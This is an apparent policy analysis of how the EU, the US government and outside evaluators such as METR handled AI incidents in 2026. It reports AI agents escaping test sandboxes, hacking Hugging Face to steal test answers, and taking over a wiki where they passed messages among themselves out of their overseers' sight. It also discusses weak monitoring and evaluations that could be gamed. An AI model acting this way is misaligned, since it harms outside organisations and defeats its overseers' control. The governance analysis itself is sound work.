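In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and it kept the models in an isolated computing environment without internet access. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model used a previously unknown flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

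The escape took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. Benifei was speaking as a member of Parliament, so the Commission may have been told privately, but no official has said that OpenAI informed it before the public disclosure.

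OpenAI may not have been hiding anything at first. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI did not know about the breach until Hugging Face published its post. A duty to report could not have produced the information before then, though a duty to monitor the tests closely might have.

Once OpenAI knew, it could choose how much to disclose. Arnold and Llerena list basic questions that its public account left open, such as how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the models had received, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. The answers matter a great deal for a safety rule, because better engineering would fix a badly built sandbox, but if the sandbox was well built, the models were more dangerous than most people had assumed.

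It is also unclear whether the EU's rules required a report. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If that deadline applied, and OpenAI learned of the breach on 16 July, its report was due on 21 July, the day it told the public. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55's duties apply to models on the market, and OpenAI said that the unreleased model was mainly responsible. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

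Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act works like a product safety law, built around the moment a company puts a product on sale. This usually makes sense, because a car maker's prototype rarely harms anyone outside the test track. But an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

### Two other incidents at OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes code for the programming language Ruby. The Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report. Soares says the Act required one.

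In the spring, OpenAI agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts over two months and passed messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company's leaders had known for weeks, so this was hidden information in the ordinary sense.

OpenAI filed a report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when. The code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, and it is unclear which deadline applied. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable damage, but the episode suggested that OpenAI could lose track of its own models for two months. The code's deadlines are better suited to incidents that cause harm than to warning signs like this one.

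### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, IAPP reported, while Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. However, Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered the agency access to the model. At that time, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

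On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and restrict or recall a model. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing a request for information. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could disclose what a company's own report left out.

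The European Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright. The safety questions covered protection against security threats, access for independent testers and monitoring after release. Only 22 companies appear on the Commission's list of signatories, so some recipients cannot have signed the code.

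According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the AI Office had not written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The code's terms promised cooperative companies roughly this treatment. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, also describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers, so he saw this from their side.

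The AI Office soon became more demanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported from a Euronews article of 14 October. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

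The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk.

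Even if that argument fails, the code may help the Commission. In the code, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cybersecurity incidents and add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether the companies have kept these promises. That would be easier than proving they breached the vague duty to reduce systemic risks.

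### Who fills the remaining gaps

The code left some of its terms vague. For example, one commitment requires developers to decide who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. In October 2026 the Commission published a report on how to interpret this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), with a detailed checklist. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the code, so the bargaining over what the rules mean has continued since July 2025.

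OpenAI wants to fill another gap itself, the lack of a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend. After confirming the wiki incident, it said that neither it nor the wider AI community had such a standard. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI was drafting a framework with the cooperation of several government agencies and promised to share it within weeks. The draft could be useful because OpenAI knows more than any regulator about such incidents. But OpenAI also has the most incidents to report, and it would be proposing which ones count.

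Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that legislators should expand the existing laws instead. In Europe, several think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made a related complaint in an open letter that Uuk summarised in November. They wrote that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, starting with developers' computing power use and evaluation results.

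## The White House framework and accord of 2026

The European Union bargained with developers over how they would meet duties already set by law. The US federal government had no such duties to build on, so in 2026 it asked developers to cooperate. An executive order in June invited them to let officials examine their most capable models before release. In September six companies promised President Donald Trump that they would tighten their internal controls and hire outside auditors. Neither arrangement includes penalties for companies that ignore it.

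### The executive order of 2 June

The order was mainly a response to AI-assisted hacking. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic had by then reported that one of its models had found thousands of security vulnerabilities. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate in the administration over how far national security concerns should override its preference for light regulation.

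Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, formerly his "AI czar", and other technology leaders. The order he signed on 2 June sets up a procedure with five steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark, which is a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack. They also set a threshold.
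2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other national security officials. A model that crosses the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer may give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before release.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who also get the model early.

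Participation is voluntary for developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The order also states that it does not authorize any new mandatory licensing or preclearance (DLA Piper, 2026).

Lawyers' summaries differ on when the 30 days end. Mayer Brown (2026) write that the government gets access before the model's broader release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* quotes the order as referring to release to "other trusted partners". On that reading, a developer that then gave its partners two weeks with the model before releasing it publicly would keep it from the public for up to 44 days.

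If a model can find flaws in software that banks or power stations use, early access lets officials and the chosen companies find and repair those flaws before criminals get the same model.

The government can test a model's hacking ability itself, so it does not have to rely on what the developer says about this danger. Ofgem could not run an electricity network for a month to see what it cost. But the procedure covers only hacking, so a developer that found its model could help make a biological weapon would have no reason to report it under the order. The access period is also tied to release, so it would not have covered the internal test that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could have consulted the government about its unreleased model while building it, but it did not have to.

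The postponement in May meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. Technology leaders reportedly lobbied the president, and the order became narrower within two weeks. To meet the rest of the test, a critic would have to compare the two versions of the order and show that the public interest required the dropped terms.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework for early access. They held talks with developers, completed the framework in early August and decided not to publish it.

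There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, avoiding designation without making the model any less dangerous. Publishing the benchmark would also show hostile governments which attacks American officials fear most. Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to share their models. Texaco went to court to keep its petrol baselines from competitors. The June order is meant to prevent similar disputes by promising to protect intellectual property and limit disclosure.

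The process was also fast. The American agencies took about two months, though their task was much narrower than earlier ones. The EU's experts took about ten months to write their code, and the Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules took an average of 1,013 days. Speed matters because a rule on AI hacking that took three years to write would probably describe models that few people still used.

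These arguments are weaker for the rest of the framework, such as how a company applies, who may handle its model and what happens if the tests reveal a serious danger. The government could publish all of that without disclosing any test questions.

Secrecy also favours the companies that have read the framework. They can plan their releases around it, while a newcomer has to approach the government to learn the terms. Suppose two companies would each earn $2 million a day from a new model. One arranges for the government's 30 days to run while it finishes other work. The other learns the terms only when its model is ready, so it loses up to $60 million in sales.

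The choice of trusted partners could give some customers a similar advantage over others. A bank with early access could repair its systems before a rival bank had seen the model. In return for access, the government may ask partners for sensitive information and continuing collaboration, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Without published criteria, a company that was not chosen cannot tell whether its security was inadequate or it lacked the right contacts.

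Outsiders cannot check much of this, including whether the benchmark measures real hacking ability and whether the NSA applies the threshold equally to competitors. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers, but only as they think appropriate. Members of Congress who can see classified material are better placed to ask about it.

The framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This seems backwards for a dangerous ability, because a company can filter or withdraw a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall downloaded copies. The exemption does spare universities and small developers a review that would strain their resources. And as long as open-weight models trail the best closed ones, officials will usually have already examined similar abilities in closed models. The exemption makes little difference while the framework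 is voluntary, since any developer can decline. It would matter much more if Congress made the review compulsory, because a developer could then avoid it by releasing its model's weights.

### How voluntary is early access?

Under the June order, a developer that declines to take part can officially release its model whenever it likes. However, the government reportedly used export controls and release restrictions against particular models in June. The order is unlikely to have been the legal basis for this, since it disclaims any new licensing power, so officials would have had to use older powers or informal pressure. How voluntary the framework is depends largely on whether those reports are right.

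If they are, developers may cooperate without anyone threatening them. Suppose that giving the government 30 days costs a developer $60 million in delayed sales, while a restriction on the model would cost it $1 billion. The developer will cooperate if it thinks that refusing would raise the chance of a restriction by more than 6 percentage points. Seeing this happen to one competitor might convince it.

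A regulator can use pressure like this legitimately, as Ofcom did with BT in 2005. But Ofcom needed reasonable grounds to threaten an inquiry, and it published both its suspicions and BT's proposed terms for comment. An AI developer dealing with an unpublished framework and discretionary powers knows less about what would satisfy the government and can't see whether a competitor got easier treatment.

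The same powers could discourage developers from revealing information, much as the ratchet effect does. If officials may restrict a model that scores highly on their tests, its developer has a reason to consult them as late as possible, or to supply a version with extra safeguards switched on. If every developer takes part because it fears the alternative, officials can no longer use participation to tell careful developers from careless ones.

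### The accord of 29 September

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models reached external systems. On 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House and published a two-page agreement, with signatures on one of the pages. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The agreement is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

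The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
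3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

Because the controls apply during training, the accord covers some of the activity that the June order missed. It also covers more dangers than the order did. But it does not say how thorough an audit must be or name any auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes.

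American developers had made similar promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), committing to internal and external testing for biological, cyber and other risks. Those promises applied only to models more powerful than any then released, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. No lasting federal regulation followed. The 2026 accord adds board oversight, but it also defers regulation, stating only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

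Trump defended self-regulation partly by telling reporters that it was very hard for anyone to "get into these models" because they were so complex, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This is an argument from information asymmetry between developers and outsiders, but his own June order suggests that outsiders can examine such models, since it invites government experts to do so.

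### Promises without an enforcer

The accord sets no penalties and assigns no agency to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". When he listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, which can include breaking a public promise. Shareholders can also sue a listed company over false statements. Either kind of case would require a precise promise, and a general commitment to have internal controls is probably too vague.

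The companies had little reason to promise more, because they would have been comfortable without an accord. Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advancing technology had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus remained "elusive". Companies that did not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon, faced the same federal law as those that did.

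State law was the larger threat to the companies. California's SB 53 binds them whether or not they signed the accord, and New York's RAISE Act will too from January 2027. The industry's supporters in Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, though the Senate rejected one attempt 99 to 1 in July 2025. If the accord helped persuade Congress to override these laws, the companies could gain far more from it than they give up.

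Courts are another source of pressure and possibly of information. Duball describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking a California law on computer access in the Hugging Face incident. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs could demand documents and question witnesses under oath, as the Public Counsel does in Florida. The prospect of such disclosure could also weaken the accord's audits, because a company that expects lawsuits may prefer an auditor who finds little and records only part of it.

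Only Trump and executives of the six companies signed the accord. No independent evaluator, state government or small developer signed, and neither did Hugging Face. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Thomas proposes a system in which a federal agency would have to approve rules the industry wrote for itself. Without such an agency, the six companies could settle on standards they all already meet.

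Opinions of the accord varied, even among its signatories. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on technology at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

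### Who gets the information

The two arrangements send information to different people.

| | June framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, and misalignment |
| Stage covered | Before release | Training and deployment |
| Who examines the model or its controls | Government agencies | Company staff and an auditor the company hires |
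| Who receives the results | The government, and others if officials agree | A committee of the company's board |
| What the public can read | The order, but not the framework | The accord, whose four points include no duty to publish audits |
| If a company declines | Ordinary release, unless officials use other powers | No federal penalty, but state laws still apply |

Under the accord, bad news goes to the company's directors and may go no further. Telling the directors could still be useful. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to ignore such a warning if the safety team also reported to independent directors. But if the directors ignored it too, the government might learn of the problem only after an accident.

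The administration began asking for more in October. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). This gave the FTC a role after all. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the task force took its first action after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing.

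In mid-October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) described this as an instruction to report rogue behaviour. Such reports could give the government information that the accord does not require companies to share. But developers can report only the incidents they notice, and OpenAI reportedly missed the Hugging Face breach at first.

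### The deadlines set in December

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. The statement names SpaceX where the September reports named xAI, and Elon Musk runs both companies.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
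| End of 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is keeping its promises |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. Meeting the deadline shows much less about the quality of the audit, since a company could meet it by paying for a two-week review of its paperwork. The companies have not agreed on a date for the audits to finish.

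Companies are to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for writing their own minimum standards, so an auditor may have to agree on the scope and price of an audit without knowing what it will measure. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that it was still unclear which "key areas" the controls must monitor.

### Congress after the midterm elections

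Some bills in Congress would replace these promises with legal duties. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar developers from deploying the largest models unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The minimum fine might not deter a developer that earned $2 million a day from a new model, since it could pay the fine and still make money unless a court ordered it to stop.

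Another bill from the same month, the AI LEAD Act, would let people harmed by AI systems sue the developers under federal product liability law. It might help where regulators lack information, because a developer that expected to pay for harm would have its own reason to look for dangers. But like any liability rule, it could not make a company pay more than it owns.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills it has not passed will then lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November's elections and take control in January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and any bill needs either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, which the Democrats cannot reach alone.

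The new majorities can hold committee hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, so they could demand the audit reports that the accord lets companies keep private. They could also ask for the unpublished framework, though the administration might resist. This leaves the companies with a worse fallback than in September, because a missed deadline would give the new majorities an argument for legislation. The task force set the December deadlines a month after the election, but there is no direct evidence that the result prompted them.

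## What outside reviewers learned inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The White House accord commits six companies to engaging outside auditors by the end of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had already given some outside reviewers access, including METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses whether developers of advanced AI are on track to lose control of it. In October and November METR published three reviews of Anthropic, which let readers compare what the company had told the public with what METR concluded after seeing more.

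Anthropic had published its own account in August, the *Risk Report* (2026), which covers misalignment, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also showed METR a fuller version that it did not publish.

### What METR could see and publish

The three reviews had different terms.

| | Misalignment (20 October) | Speed of research (5 November) | The August report's section on automated research (5 November) |
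|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The unpublished version of the August report | Internal data and interviews, over 11 weeks | The unpublished version of the report and the data from the 11-week study |
| What Anthropic could do to the text | Veto it or redact any part | Redact non-public information | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |

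Anthropic removed nothing from the misalignment review, although it had the most power over that review. It removed a great deal from the longer study, for which it had shared the most information, probably because that study drew on figures a competitor would want, while the misalignment review drew on a single document. A developer that gives a reviewer deeper access therefore has more to keep out of the published findings.

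For both November reviews, METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material. This let readers know that there was evidence they could not see.

### The same conclusion for a different reason

In the public report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had not noticed. It also argued that its safeguards would probably limit many kinds of harm, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July.

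Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that appeared only in the unpublished version led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested.

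A regulator would draw different lessons from the two arguments. If safeguards keep the risk low, the developer can keep using them on its next model. But if the risk is low because the model is limited, that protection weakens as models become more capable, and the regulator has to ask for better safeguards before the next model arrives.

METR's team read Anthropic's account without inspecting the systems it described, so they could test the company's reasoning but not most of its facts. They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. After its first review of this kind, in October 2025, METR had warned that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

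### How much AI was speeding up research

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staffing data and employee surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on tasks with clear answers about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

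The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. What used to be a year's progress would take about eleven months at the low end of that range and about four at the high end. The results also don't show how much faster the models are improving at work without clear answers.

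The scores of the unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could make that argument. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which can be well before the public hears of it.

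The findings surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because both Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing. On that view, the companies had already disclosed the most important fact, but many experts did not believe it until an outsider checked it.

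### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The unpublished version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the unpublished version that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

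The public statement that the number was below two matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the most useful information, how far below two it was. Readers could not tell whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for research accelerated by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.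 The timing suggests the review may have had some influence, though Anthropic's stated reason differs from METR's.

METR published its view of the July models 16 weeks after the date it applied to. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it once would have in 32. A careful review therefore goes out of date sooner as AI speeds up research.

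### An incident Anthropic had missed

Access to records can also uncover facts that the developer does not know. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did in each session. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company noticed a set the search had missed.

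That set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found no other incident as serious as these four.

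Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, because it had to prepare its records for someone else to read. A regulator would not get this benefit by asking the company what it knew, since in July Anthropic would honestly have answered that there were three incidents.

A Claude model that reviews other Claude models may miss faults it shares with them. Using Claude may still have been the only practical way to read 9.2 million transcripts, and an outside reviewer would face the same problem.

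### What the developer decides

The reviews resulted from agreements, and the developer controlled most of the terms. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR to carry out the study of its research. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data. Brinsa reports that METR still got more access than it expected.

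The terms have become more generous. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), says Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analyses.

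Losing the veto matters even though Anthropic did not use it in October, because when a developer can block a review, the public sees only the reviews it allowed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, raised a similar problem by giving companies a "silent exit" option. If ten companies joined such a study and three left quietly after bad results, readers would see seven reassuring assessments and have no reason to think any companies were missing.

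Outsiders normally cannot see the four companies' most capable internal models or the models' unedited reasoning, but METR got access to both in return for accepting such terms. A stricter condition might have produced a more complete public report about fewer companies.

OpenAI also at first planned to give METR only two days on site to investigate its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach, but it invited the team back twice because the first data had been too limited. In a separate review on 22 October, listed in METR's *Updates*, two outside researchers, one from METR, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents.

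### Why developers redact

Anthropic gives two general reasons for withholding safety information from the public. Some of it could help people misuse a model, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company wants evaluators to see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

For the November study, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This could be for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI progress was already too fast to control, and if so, publishing a faster way to train models would make that problem worse. But removing this information also protects the company's lead over its competitors, and readers who cannot see the passage cannot tell which purpose the redaction mainly serves.

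METR has sometimes accepted a developer's reasons for withholding information. For its March review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five redactions. Anthropic said they were needed to protect intellectual property and public safety, and METR considered them acceptable.

Information can also leak from an evaluator, so a developer that shares its training data with several evaluators has to trust the security of each one. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which gave access only to publicly available models, and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believed the attackers had not reached anything sensitive.

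The redactions in November still removed important evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of what had convinced it, and Anthropic removed its analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. A regulator deciding how soon to require stronger safeguards would need that analysis, because the date depends on whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

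### How independent is METR?

METR gets most of its money from donors, including foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A small part comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR takes no payment from AI companies and no donations from people who work at frontier developers, but it does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models. In August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months.

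Developers do not pay METR, so they cannot threaten to withhold payment as they could with a paid auditor. But they can refuse to invite METR back, and it would then lose much of what makes its work valuable.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end any authority METR has.

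METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. After discussing changes with the company, METR published both its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to publish such criticism. Friendships could still affect smaller judgements, such as which of several estimates to emphasise, and outsiders would struggle to notice this when the evidence is redacted.

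### When a government does the testing

The UK AI Security Institute tests models itself. No British law requires developers to hand over their models, so the institute also depends on developers' agreement. It still published a damaging result about Claude Mythos 5 on 4 August, eleven weeks before Anthropic published its own analysis.

The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on models for general release. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended limits in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

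METR's study of Anthropic's research showed how quickly the company was improving its models and when staff began to use them. Nobody could have learned either fact by testing one finished model, which only shows how that model behaves. A regulator would want access to both the models and the research, but a developer might agree to one and refuse the other.

METR's contract with the AI Office gives European regulators some of METR's expertise, but not necessarily the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The office would have to ask Anthropic for that evidence, and could use its power to demand documents if the company refused.

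### What to share before and during training

METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate basis for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer has it. For example, OpenAI mainly blamed an unreleased model for the Hugging Face breach, which occurred about two weeks after METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026.

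In Amodei's September pledge, Anthropic promised to let embedded evaluators help assess the training process as well as finished models, and called on other developers to do the same. METR had already seen some information of this kind in its 11-week study, including a forecast of how a future model would perform. Forecasts are especially useful to regulators because they leave time to require safeguards before a model exists.

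Different information could go to different people. Forecasts and training data would help competitors, which is a reason to limit them to evaluators and governments. The number of incidents, or the date staff began using a new model, would help competitors much less, so there is little reason to keep these from the public. The same applies to Anthropic's claim about a factor of two, because the company had already published an upper limit and could have given its actual estimate without explaining how it achieved the speed-up.

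In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for publishing much more. She says it is too early to talk of auditing because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Without the agreed standards that financial auditors can apply, AI evaluators have to rely on judgement, and other researchers cannot improve on that judgement or build a standard from it unless they can see the evidence.

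### Can access replace negotiation?

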